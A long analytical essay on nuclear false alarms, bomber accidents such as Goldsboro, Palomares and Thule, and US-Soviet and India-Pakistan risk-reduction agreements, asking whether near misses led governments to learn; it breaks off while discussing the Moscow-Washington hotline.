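Accounts differ on which alarm woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with a report of 2,200 missiles. The National Security Archive collection, following a memoir, dates the call to November 1979. Kimball (2019), in an anniversary article for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980. June is more likely, because the hour matches and a chip turning zeros into twos would produce a number like 2,200.

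After the November alarm, the government approved a separate test centre in less than two months, instead of the usual twelve to eighteen, and the centre began operating in September 1980. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, gives the cost as $16 million. After the June alarms, NORAD stopped using blank attack warnings as test messages and installed a display of what it was sending to other command posts, which it previously could not see. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the sensors' own data before alerting crews.

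These were sensible repairs to known faults, but they could not prevent new ones. Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter to expect another false alert from some unrelated malfunction. False reports were still occurring in 1985, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

The alarms also did little to change how quickly the United States could launch. In the autumn of 1979 William Odom, a military officer on the White House staff, argued against firing missiles in response to electronic warnings because he thought the warning systems were not good enough. The United States had recently added the option to do so to its war plan, and its land-based missiles were still on high alert more than thirty years later.

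### The alarms of 1983 and 1995

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a satellite control centre south of Moscow when the system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the ground radars showed nothing, and that he did not trust the new satellites. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

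Petrov, whom popular accounts often credit with preventing a nuclear war, did not control any missiles, and his superiors might have dismissed the alarm themselves. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, found that the Soviet Union never had complete warning coverage and gave the system a limited role in its nuclear operations. The system had to detect a massive attack, not isolated launches. An alarm showing five missiles was therefore less likely to lead to a launch than popular accounts suggest, though it came at a very tense time, weeks before the NATO exercise Able Archer 83.

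The Soviet authorities kept the alarm secret and reprimanded Petrov for failing to fill in his log. Engineers reportedly changed the system to check one satellite's data against another's. The public learned of the episode only in the 1990s.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had given notice weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the Russian radar crews, and the rocket looked to them like a missile from an American submarine. Officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, which linked him to his commanders, before the radar showed that the rocket was flying away from Russia. Yeltsin told reporters the next day that he had used the briefcase. Specialists disagree about how close Russia came to a launch order. Norway and Russia reportedly tightened their procedures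 for passing on launch notices, and the incident became a standard argument for more ambitious measures.

### The warning centre that never opened

In September 1998 Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed that their countries would share data on missile launches, mainly because Russia's warning system was decaying. A country that cannot tell whether it is under attack may launch by mistake, so the United States had an interest in giving Russia better information. But Steinbruner points out in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* that the two governments had done little preparation and that both presidents were politically weak. Talks stopped in the spring of 1999, when Russia objected to NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia.

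Fear of computer failures at the start of 2000 revived the idea. From 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000, eighteen Russian officers worked with Americans at a temporary missile-monitoring centre in Colorado. The collaboration went well, perhaps because the job was small and nobody could postpone the deadline.

On 4 June 2000 Clinton and Russia's new president, Vladimir Putin, signed an agreement for a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. Americans and Russians would run it together and report each launch their systems detected, with its time, place and direction. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) took effect on signature and scheduled the opening for 365 days later. But construction could not begin until the two sides had agreed who would be liable for damage, and the memorandum left taxes to be settled later. Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning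 center* (2000) reported that the centre would cost only $7 million and occupy a renovated schoolhouse.

The project missed its opening date. President George W. Bush's administration put it under review in early 2001, and by June the building stood abandoned on an overgrown lot, where teenagers reportedly went to drink. A Pentagon official told a seminar that year that Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on the equipment it brought in and accept liability for the construction, Fox News reported. American officials feared setting a precedent for other projects. In May 2001 a fire gutted the control centre where Petrov had worked and appears to have cut contact with four warning satellites, according to Bleek's *Fire Shuts Down Russian Early-Warning System*. The project remained stalled after the fire.

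In late 2006 the two governments settled their tax and liability dispute over a different project, which gave them a model to copy for the centre. But by April 2007 Russian officials were linking the centre to another dispute, over American plans to put ten missile interceptors in Poland, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle*. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev promised further work on data sharing in June 2010, three weeks after the memorandum's original ten-year term had run out. The centre, which never opened, still did not exist at that point, according to *Russia, U.S. Working on Joint Launch Notification* (Collina 2010).

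Taxes explain part of the delay, but two governments that badly wanted a $7 million building could have settled the tax bill sooner. No leader was willing to push the project through, and political disputes kept stalling it. False alarms are most dangerous during a confrontation, and Geoffrey Forden, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2001 that Russian officers would not trust American data then. He said the United States should help Russia repair its own system instead.

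The design had weaknesses too. The centre would have received processed reports instead of raw sensor data, because neither side wanted to reveal how its sensors worked. Steinbruner thought the reports would be too imprecise for commanders to judge the size or targets of an attack. In its first phase the centre would have covered only long-range weapons and rockets that put objects into orbit, so it would not have covered a research rocket like the one in 1995.

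### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

From the early 1960s, the US Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept about a dozen B-52s armed with hydrogen bombs in the air at all times, so that a surprise attack could not destroy the whole force on the ground. This airborne alert made accidents more likely because the bombers flew long missions and refuelled in mid-air.

On 24 January 1961 one of these bombers broke up near Goldsboro, and two bombs fell. One came down by parachute and went through most of the steps needed to arm it. In a 1969 memorandum, an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, concluded that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. The public knew about the crash, but officials played down the danger, and SAC continued the flights. The memorandum became public only in 2013.

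On 17 January 1966, a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain. Three of the bombs landed around the village, and the conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium. The Navy took about eighty days to recover the fourth from the sea. Spain banned aircraft carrying nuclear weapons from flying over its territory. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, wanted to end the airborne alert flights that year, mainly because they were expensive and missiles had made them less necessary. The military objected, and they compromised on about four flights a day.

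On 21 January 1968 a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near the American base at Thule, Greenland. The bombs' conventional explosives detonated and spread plutonium over the ice. The accident caused a political scandal in Denmark because Greenland was Danish and the country's declared policy did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory. Strategic Air Command stopped carrying nuclear weapons on its airborne alert flights almost immediately.

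The crash at Thule determined when the flights ended, but the case for them had been weakening for years. The flights had continued after the accident at Goldsboro, which probably came closest to a nuclear explosion but happened in the United States, where the government could control what people knew. The accidents at Palomares and Thule contaminated land or ice belonging to allies, who could refuse permission for flights or bases.

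The accidents also influenced weapon design. In 1968 the Pentagon set a standard that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion should be below one in a million in a crash or fire, and below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. Engineers met it partly with a "strong link", which keeps electricity from the detonators unless it receives a particular signal, and a "weak link", which fails safely in a fire before the strong link can give way. This design entered service in 1977, but older weapons without it remained until the end of the Cold War.

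### Why the United States put locks on its weapons

A permissive action link is a lock built into a nuclear weapon. It keeps the arming circuit open until someone enters the correct code, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The dates suggest that something other than accidents led to these locks, though people often describe them as a lesson from accidents.

Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, recommended coded locks for nuclear weapons in 1958. In late 1960 members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in Europe and found allied aircraft ready to take off with American nuclear bombs, in some places with a single American sentry guarding them. The weapons were legally in American custody, but the allied pilots could probably have taken them. The committee urged better control in February 1961, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered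 locks for the weapons in NATO countries.

The tour came before Goldsboro, and Kennedy's order covered weapons in Europe, not those on bombers over North Carolina. Locks are meant to stop unauthorised people from using a weapon, whereas the danger at Goldsboro was stray electricity in an aircraft breaking apart. Worries about custody were therefore the main reason for the locks. Accidents may have added to the unease, since McNamara told colleagues in January 1963 that an explosion had been avoided in one crash only because two wires did not cross.

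The United States also wanted the Soviet Union to have something similar. A Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech in December 1962, partly hoping that Soviet engineers would copy it.

### The 1971 accidents agreement

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. Each promised to keep improving its own safeguards and to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. They also promised to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or suffered interference that could create such a risk, and to announce in advance any missile test that would extend beyond their own territory in the other's direction. They would use the hotline for urgent messages.

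The US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents came more than three years after Thule, although Palomares and Thule had made accidents an obvious subject for one. It grew out of the SALT negotiations that began in November 1969. Limits on missiles were proving hard to settle, and accidents were easier to discuss. Soviet negotiators also worried that a third country, meaning China, might provoke a war between the superpowers. The negotiations explain the agreement's timing, though the accidents probably influenced its content.

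The agreement let each government decide whether an incident was dangerous enough to report. In November 1979 Brezhnev complained only after American newspapers had reported the false alarm. American officials could argue that they had recognised the mistake within minutes, so there was no risk of war to report. On that reading, the duty to notify would seldom apply to false alarms.

Some agreements were secret. In September 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a protocol on messages about nuclear incidents, and the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) found no sign that it was public before 2013. Other secret agreements may exist, so the known record could be missing agreements as well as domestic fixes.

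### Did the organisations learn?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of nuclear close calls to test two theories. Todd La Porte and other high-reliability theorists, who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, concluded that organisations can run dangerous operations with very few serious accidents if their leaders prioritise safety, back up people and equipment, train constantly and learn from errors. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are "normal", meaning they are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and whose failures spread too quickly to stop.

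Sagan reasoned that nuclear command should be an easy case for the high-reliability theorists, since no organisation had better reasons to avoid a mistake. But he found many dangerous errors, some of them repeated. On 28 October 1962, the last day of the Cuban crisis, a radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile had been launched from Cuba, because a test tape was running when a satellite appeared over the horizon. In 1979 NORAD again mistook test data for an attack.

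He blamed this partly on secrecy, which kept people in one part of the system from hearing about errors in another. Organisational interest made it worse, because officers who reported a design failure could damage their careers and their service's budget. It was easier to blame an operator or a cheap part. Safety measures could also create new dangers. The bomber that crashed near Thule was monitoring a warning radar so that SAC could tell an attack on the radar from a communications failure. If the bomber had hit the radar, SAC could have lost contact with both and mistaken the accident for a Soviet strike.

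La Porte and his colleagues replied that Sagan had exaggerated the disagreement, since they had never promised that good organisation could prevent every accident. They wanted to explain how some organisations performed so well for so long. The nuclear record also fits that modest claim, because no American weapon has accidentally produced a nuclear explosion. Hart and Goldwater similarly argued that the system as a whole had worked during the June 1980 false alarm because people caught the computer's error. The National Security Archive notes that NORAD launched no fighters that time, so it had learned something from the false alarm in November 1979.

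But Sagan is more convincing about learning. Hart and Goldwater also found that before June 1980 NORAD had kept no record of false data from computer or communications faults, which its spokesmen thought might occur two or three times a year. Without such a record, NORAD would have struggled to learn from these faults. It had asked for a separate test computer before November 1979 but got one only after the public scare, which suggests that embarrassment did as much as danger to secure the funding.

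### Why agreements were rare

Each of the seven events led to at least a technical or procedural change, or added to the pressure for one. The 1971 agreement is the only working agreement between the superpowers with a plausible, though loose, link to any of them. The Joint Data Exchange Center was more closely connected to fears of a false alarm, but it never began operating.

An agreement, unlike a domestic fix, would have required a government to admit to its rival that its nuclear forces were less reliable than it claimed. In November 1979, NATO was about to decide whether to put new American missiles in Europe. The State Department briefed the allies on the false alarm before it replied to Brezhnev, because it wanted to stop the Soviet Union from using the incident to cast doubt on American control of nuclear weapons. Apologising to Brezhnev, or offering him talks on warning errors,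 would have made that harder.

Sharing procedures would be less demanding for rivals than sharing live data. Hayes (2026) analyzed the American military's current instructions for detecting missile attacks and handling warning errors, and proposed that nuclear-armed states start by showing each other such rules.

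## Did later nuclear crises have the same effect?

People often compare the autumn of 1983 with the Cuban crisis. India and Pakistan have also had at least six serious confrontations since 1986. Agreements followed some of these episodes, but usually after years rather than months, and the crisis was seldom the main reason.

### The war scare of 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. The false alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed came later that month. NATO was about to place new American missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet officials claimed that the missiles could reach Moscow.

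From 7 to 11 November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in Able Archer 83, the last part of a yearly series of exercises. Staff in command posts worked through a scenario in which Soviet forces had invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons. Part of the Soviet air force responded with a real alert. Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, described it in a 1989 memorandum that the Office of the Historian has published. Soviet commanders in East Germany ordered one squadron in each fighter-bomber regiment to arm its aircraft and be ready within 30 minutes. If the order applied to every regiment, at least 108 aircraft were on alert.

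Perroots advised his commander not to raise American readiness in return. Weeks later he saw an intercept showing that another Soviet air army had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. He wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given if he had known this in November.

American officials disagreed about what the alert meant. In May and August 1984 the intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict, and that Soviet talk of war was propaganda against the new missiles. Perroots was not satisfied, and his memorandum led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, to review the question again. After more than 75 interviews, the board reported in February 1990 that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It called the 1984 estimates overconfident.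 Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published the review in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* after trying for twelve years to get it declassified, and they consider it the strongest evidence that the danger was real.

However, the board had interviewed only American and British officials. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles used archives from the former Warsaw Pact countries and reached the opposite conclusion. He traces most accounts of a near-war to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Gordievsky said Moscow feared the exercise was cover for an attack, and connected this fear to Project RYaN, a Soviet programme for spotting preparations for a nuclear strike. RYaN was supposed to combine hundreds of signs, such as blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and unusually full car parks in Washington. But in October 1983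 the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions about the programme "have yet to be taken". Its list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986.

Miles also looked for signs of alarm among Soviet leaders and found none. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. East German military intelligence had an accurate outline of the exercise beforehand, and a spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. According to Miles, the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to nuclear weapons, which would have been strange if anyone had expected a real attack.

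Soviet leaders probably did not fear an attack that week, and Miles has much better evidence on this than the board did. He is less convincing about the air force. Gordievsky knew nothing of the military alert, so doubts about his story do not weaken the evidence from American intercepts. According to the 1990 review, most Soviet flights were also suspended until 10 November, apparently to keep aircraft available for combat, which fits poorly with an alert that ended on the 9th. Many of Miles's witnesses were retired officers speaking years later, and the KGB's archives remain closed to scholars.

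If Perroots had recommended an alert of his own, local commanders on both sides might have kept reacting to each other. Able Archer may therefore have been a near miss even if no Soviet leader considered war. It still differed from October 1962, when both leaders knew of the danger at the time. Buchleiter, who argues that nuclear crises promote arms control, leaves Able Archer out of his case and cites Miles as the reason.

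### Did the scare change Reagan?

Miles's findings do not settle whether the scare affected American policy, because President Ronald Reagan could have learned from a danger he believed in even if it was not real. On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to reassure them. He and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had been discussing new channels to Moscow. In June 1984 he read a CIA memorandum on Soviet military activity during the scare and called the events "really scary". He also remarked during this period that "maybe they are scared of us" and that he wanted to explore this face to face, according to documents posted by the National Security Archive.

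Able Archer itself probably had little influence on the diary entry. Jones and colleagues note that the president's daily intelligence briefings during the exercise did not mention it or the Soviet response. Other things had also been worrying him. In October he had watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on a Kansas town, which left him "greatly depressed". The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* adds that he received his first briefing on the nuclear war plans at about the same time, and heard that even a "winnable" war would kill at least 60 million people.

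Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser at the time, denied in 1988 that the scare had changed policy. He remembered discussing reports of Soviet fear several times with Reagan, who thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending and meant to ignore them either way. According to McFarlane, Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second, so his conciliatory speech of January 1984 was part of a "long-planned shift".

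McFarlane's account is useful because he was present, but he had a reason to present the policy as a plan that had worked. The diary suggests that Reagan had more sympathy for Soviet fears than McFarlane remembered. The scare, together with the film and the briefing, probably strengthened Reagan's wish to talk, but there is no good evidence that it created that wish.

### The agreements of 1987 and 1988

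The two governments signed three notable agreements in the next few years. In September 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. In December they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In May 1988 they agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching any long-range ballistic missile from land or sea.

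The centres, which opened in the spring of 1988, are offices connected by a dedicated communications link. Their staff exchange routine notices, such as those for missile tests, and leave the hotline free for leaders. In 1982, well before Able Archer, the American senators Henry Jackson and Sam Nunn were promoting a more ambitious joint crisis centre, partly because they worried that a third country or a terrorist group might start a war between the superpowers by setting off a bomb. The Defense Department studied the idea and in April 1983 recommended smaller steps, including a facsimile machine for the hotline. The Soviet Union agreed to the facsimile machine in July 1984. Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to look at the centres when they met in Geneva in November 1985. The final version had a separate office in each country instead of a shared one.

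As with the hotline in 1962, a proposal for the centres existed before the crisis. But the hotline agreement took eight months, while the centres took almost four years, during which the Soviet leadership changed. The launch-notification agreement also built on an earlier measure, a narrower 1971 promise to announce some missile tests. Both measures were cheap and uncontroversial by then, and improved relations explain their timing better than Able Archer does.

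The INF Treaty is even harder to credit to the scare. In November 1981, Reagan had already proposed eliminating the missiles it banned. On 23 November 1983, less than two weeks after Able Archer ended, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks because the West German parliament had just approved the deployment of new American missiles. So this near miss was at first followed by less negotiation, the opposite of what happened in 1963. The talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev took office. He then gave up two old Soviet positions: the demand that any agreement on these missiles depend on limits to Reagan's planned missile defences, and the refusal to allow inspectors on Soviet soil.

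Able Archer cannot have frightened Gorbachev into making concessions, because he later said the matter never came to his attention, although he sat on the Politburo at the time. He inherited a slowing economy with a very large military burden, and he needed calmer relations with the West to reform it. But his willingness to break with earlier policy mattered more than economic weakness, because the economy had been slowing for years under leaders who made no comparable offer, and the missiles themselves were a small part of military spending. An essay published by E-International Relations also gives some credit to European peace movements, which had made the missiles a political liability for NATO governments.

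The scare may have made Reagan more willing to negotiate, which mattered because a treaty needs both sides to agree. But he had no willing Soviet counterpart until Gorbachev took power in 1985. The treaty they signed went much further than anything Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed to, and it resulted from a thaw in relations rather than a narrow escape.

### India and Pakistan before 1999

In the winter of 1986–87 the Indian army held an enormous exercise, Brasstacks, near the border with Pakistan. Pakistan feared it was cover for an invasion and moved its forces forward. By January 1987 two large armies were facing each other, and the governments negotiated a withdrawal in stages. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan was close to having one.

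On 31 December 1988 India and Pakistan signed a pact not to attack each other's nuclear installations. IAS Gyan's *Agreement on the Prohibition of Attack against Nuclear Installations and Facilities*, a study guide for Indian civil service candidates, links the pact to Brasstacks, which it says raised fears of such an attack. But India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, and Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, had announced the same promise in December 1985, a year before the exercise, so Brasstacks can at most have added urgency. The signing came nearly two years after the exercise, when Zia was dead and Benazir Bhutto had just become prime minister after Pakistan's first open election in more than a decade. Her arrival probably mattered at least as much as Brasstacks did.

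An agreement of April 1991 addresses the problem of Brasstacks more directly. It requires India and Pakistan to notify each other of large military exercises near their border, so that neither mistakes them for an invasion. By then, another crisis, over Kashmir in 1990, had given both governments a more recent reason to sign it.

The non-attack pact between India and Pakistan entered into force in January 1991. Every 1 January, each government gives the other a list of its nuclear installations. Neither publishes its list, and nobody checks that it is complete. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported the 1 January 2026 exchange in *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026), and the Indian state broadcaster News On AIR, in *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026), counted it as the 35th in a row. The Stanley Center,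 an American policy organisation, calls the pact the most enduring measure of its kind between the two countries.

### From Lahore to the accidents agreement

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and their prime ministers met in Lahore the following February. In a memorandum dated 21 February 1999, the governments promised to notify each other of ballistic missile tests and nuclear accidents, and to review their communication links. The nuclear tests and foreign pressure explain the meeting better than any near miss. Meanwhile, Pakistani troops were occupying positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India discovered them in May and fought until July to drive them out. The Kargil war produced no new safety agreement, and it stopped work on turning the Lahore promises into binding agreements.

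The next crisis began in December 2001, when gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan, and the two countries kept huge armies mobilised for about ten months. The crisis peaked in May 2002, after militants killed about 30 people at an Indian army camp. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, threatened an invasion, and Pakistan's military ruler, Pervez Musharraf, responded with missile tests and nuclear threats.

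Two agreements eventually followed. In October 2005 the governments agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, and in February 2007 they agreed to do the same for accidents with nuclear weapons. They had already promised both measures at Lahore, so the standoff did not supply the ideas. The 2007 text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs as *Agreement Between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, cites the Lahore memorandum in its opening lines. The standoff may have helped bring the two sides back to talks in 2004, but the agreements came three to five years after it, and many other causes could have contributed, including American pressure and a ceasefire in Kashmir in late 2003.

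The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* counts four nuclear agreements over forty years and none in the seventeen years to 2024. Those seventeen years include the November 2008 attack on Mumbai, in which gunmen from a Pakistan-based group killed more than 160 people, and an exchange of air strikes in February 2019. Even renewing existing agreements was slow. Officials agreed in December 2011 to extend the missile and accidents agreements by five years, at their first such talks in four years, according to Dawn's *Pakistan and India agree to extend nuclear pacts* (2011). Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that the accidents agreement was extended again in 2017, but only until 2022. Its status since then is unclear.

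### A stray missile and a short war

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan during what it described as routine maintenance. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. India acknowledged the launch two days later, after Pakistan had made it public, and dismissed three air force officers that August.

India's accidental launch of a cruise missile was a strong test of the existing agreements, but neither applied. The 2005 agreement covers only planned tests of ballistic missiles, and the 2007 agreement covers accidents involving nuclear weapons. The gap was obvious and easy to close, but the governments did not widen the duty to notify. India treated the launch as a matter of discipline and procedure, a domestic response like those that followed most nuclear false alarms.

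The fighting of May 2025 was far more serious. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and four days of air, missile and drone attacks followed. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) called it "an unusually severe military crisis", in findings quoted by Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). India hit air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, though SIPRI also found that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. A crisis channel was useful at least in this case, because the two armies' heads of operations used their direct line on 10 May to agree to stop.

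The war also brought the non-attack pact closer to a breach than any earlier crisis. Rumours spread that India had bombed Kirana Hills, a site associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme. The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor* (2026) reports that General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior officer during the fighting, said in August 2026 that India had not targeted the site. He added that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, might have come down there after failing to find a radar. Because the lists are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the pact protects the site. The two governments exchanged their lists as usual eight months after the war, which shows that the routine depends little on good relations. There is no sign of a new nuclear agreement.

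### Cohen's theory of fear

In *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, the political scientist Michael Cohen (2015) suggests why only some crises make leaders more careful. In laboratory experiments, people who have just seen frightening images, such as snakes or the attacks of September 11, accept less risk in the choices they make next. But people become much more cautious only if they believe they have some influence over the danger.

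Cohen applies this to leaders who acquire nuclear weapons and want to change their borders or their region. At first they expect the weapons to help, so they make threats or seize territory. This leads to a crisis in which they come to believe nuclear war may be hours or days away. Because they also believe they can still prevent it, the fear makes them avoid anything that might cause another such crisis. Knowing about the danger in the abstract or from reading history is not enough. He develops the argument at greater length in a later book, *When Proliferation Causes Peace*.

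His three main cases are Khrushchev in 1962, Mao Zedong in 1969 and Musharraf in 2002. Khrushchev said in December 1962, "Of course I was scared," and afterwards stopped challenging the West over Berlin and Cuba. Mao faced possible Soviet retaliation after Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island. He moved the leadership out of Beijing and feared that an aircraft bringing Soviet negotiators might be part of an attack. China has not used force against Soviet or Russian positions since. Musharraf reportedly "hardly slept" at the end of May 2002 and later pursued secret talks with India. By 2012, deaths in the Kashmir conflict had fallen from more than 4,500 in 2001 to almost the level of the late 1980s.

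Khrushchev is the strongest case, because his words and the change in his behaviour came close together. Musharraf's case is weaker, partly because the United States was pressing him to restrain militants during the same months. Cohen admits that the effect of this pressure is hard to separate from that of the crisis, but argues that Musharraf made few real concessions to Washington. India had also fenced much of the dividing line in Kashmir by 2004, which made it harder for militants to cross, regardless of what Musharraf wanted.

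Cohen's measure of fear is also flawed. He argues that the Kargil war of 1999, which Musharraf helped to plan as army chief, did not make Musharraf cautious because he did not fear nuclear war until May 2002. Part of Cohen's evidence is that Pakistani newspaper coverage was about eight times as heavy in the last week of May 2002 as in December 2001. But by his own figures, it was only two-thirds to four-fifths as heavy as during Kargil, so the same measure would put the greater alarm in 1999. Without a better measure, it is too easy to infer from a leader's continued aggression that he was not frightened enough.

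Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to more in 1987 and 1988 than Kennedy and Khrushchev did, though neither had personally expected nuclear war within hours. This does not refute Cohen, who is explaining why leaders stop taking risks rather than why they sign treaties, but it does mean that arms control does not require fear. Fear may have made Musharraf more careful, but the formal agreements took years to appear and added little to what India and Pakistan had already promised.

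If caution comes from personal experience, it should fade when the people who had it leave office. Cohen qualifies this, suggesting that a leader's successors will often have been frightened too. The Soviet record partly supports him. Leonid Brezhnev belonged to the leadership in 1962 and later signed the first limits on missiles. But in October 1973 he threatened to send troops to the Middle East, and the United States put its nuclear forces on a higher alert. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington during both the Cuban crisis and Able Archer, thought decades later that only Cuba had carried a real risk of war between the superpowers.

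India's caution of 2002 continued after Vajpayee, the prime minister at the time, lost power in 2004. His successor, Manmohan Singh, continued the talks with Musharraf and did not retaliate militarily for the Mumbai attack. That changed under Narendra Modi, who took office in 2014. India sent aircraft across the border in 2019 and struck much more widely in 2025. According to Chauhan, the air base at Sargodha was cleared for further strikes even after Pakistan had asked for talks, because India wanted to strike last.

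This is roughly what one would expect if the lesson is lost as the people who learned it leave office, over ten years or so instead of at the next election. It could also mean that Modi never felt the kind of fear Cohen describes, or that each crisis that ended without disaster persuaded Indian leaders that they could safely go further next time. Cohen also designed the theory for states trying to overturn the existing order, which in Kashmir has mostly meant Pakistan. The yearly exchange of lists has continued under all of these leaders, since officials can carry it out whether or not their leaders remember being afraid.

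## Which arrangements lasted, and why?

The lists that India and Pakistan exchange each January are one of several modest arrangements that have outlived most limits on nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia still operate the hotline of 1963, but since February 2026 no treaty has capped the number of nuclear weapons that either may deploy. They have lost the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, the INF Treaty, and New START, which limited long-range weapons. Both have also left the Open Skies Treaty, whose members may fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. In December 2026 the main arrangements compared as follows:

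| Arrangement | Signed | First in operation | Years in operation | In legal force? | In use? | Survived a later crisis or new leaders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | June 1963 | August 1963 | 63 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | October 1963 | 63 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | March 1970 | 56 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
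| Incidents at Sea Agreement | May 1972 | May 1972 | 54 | No known withdrawal | Unclear since 2022 | Yes |
| ABM Treaty | May 1972 | October 1972 | 30 | Ended June 2002 | No | Yes, until 2002 |
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | June 1988 | 31 | Ended August 2019 | No | Yes, until 2019 |
| US–Russian launch notices | May 1988 | May 1988 | 38 | Yes | Yes, according to Russia | Yes |
| India–Pakistan lists | December 1988 | January 1992 | 34 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
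| Open Skies Treaty | March 1992 | January 2002 | 19 with the US | Only for remaining members | Only by remaining members | Not with the US or Russia |
| US–China maritime talks | January 1998 | 1998 | 28 | Yes | Yes, after a break in 2022–24 | Partly |
| New START | April 2010 | February 2011 | 15 | Expired February 2026 | No | Yes, until 2026 |

A treaty can pass all three tests of durability and still end soon afterwards. The ABM Treaty survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the war scare of 1983 and the break-up of the Soviet Union. Anyone who applied the tests in 2000 would have called it durable, but the United States announced its withdrawal the next year. Past survival is therefore a weaker guide to future survival than it seems, unless one also knows what kept the arrangement going.

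### The hotline after 1963

Miller found that the hotline had worked continuously since 1963, whatever the state of relations between Washington and Moscow. The two governments also kept paying to improve it. The original cable was easy to damage. A Danish bulldozer operator once cut it, and a Finnish farmer ploughed it up. In September 1971 they therefore agreed to add satellite links, which began operating in 1978. In July 1984, while their talks on limiting missiles were suspended, they agreed to add a fax machine, and they later added email.

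The leaders first used the hotline in a crisis in June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, which Israel said they had mistaken for an Egyptian vessel. American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship. Johnson then used the hotline much as its designers had intended, telling Kosygin why the aircraft were in the air so that Soviet forces would not think the United States was joining the war.

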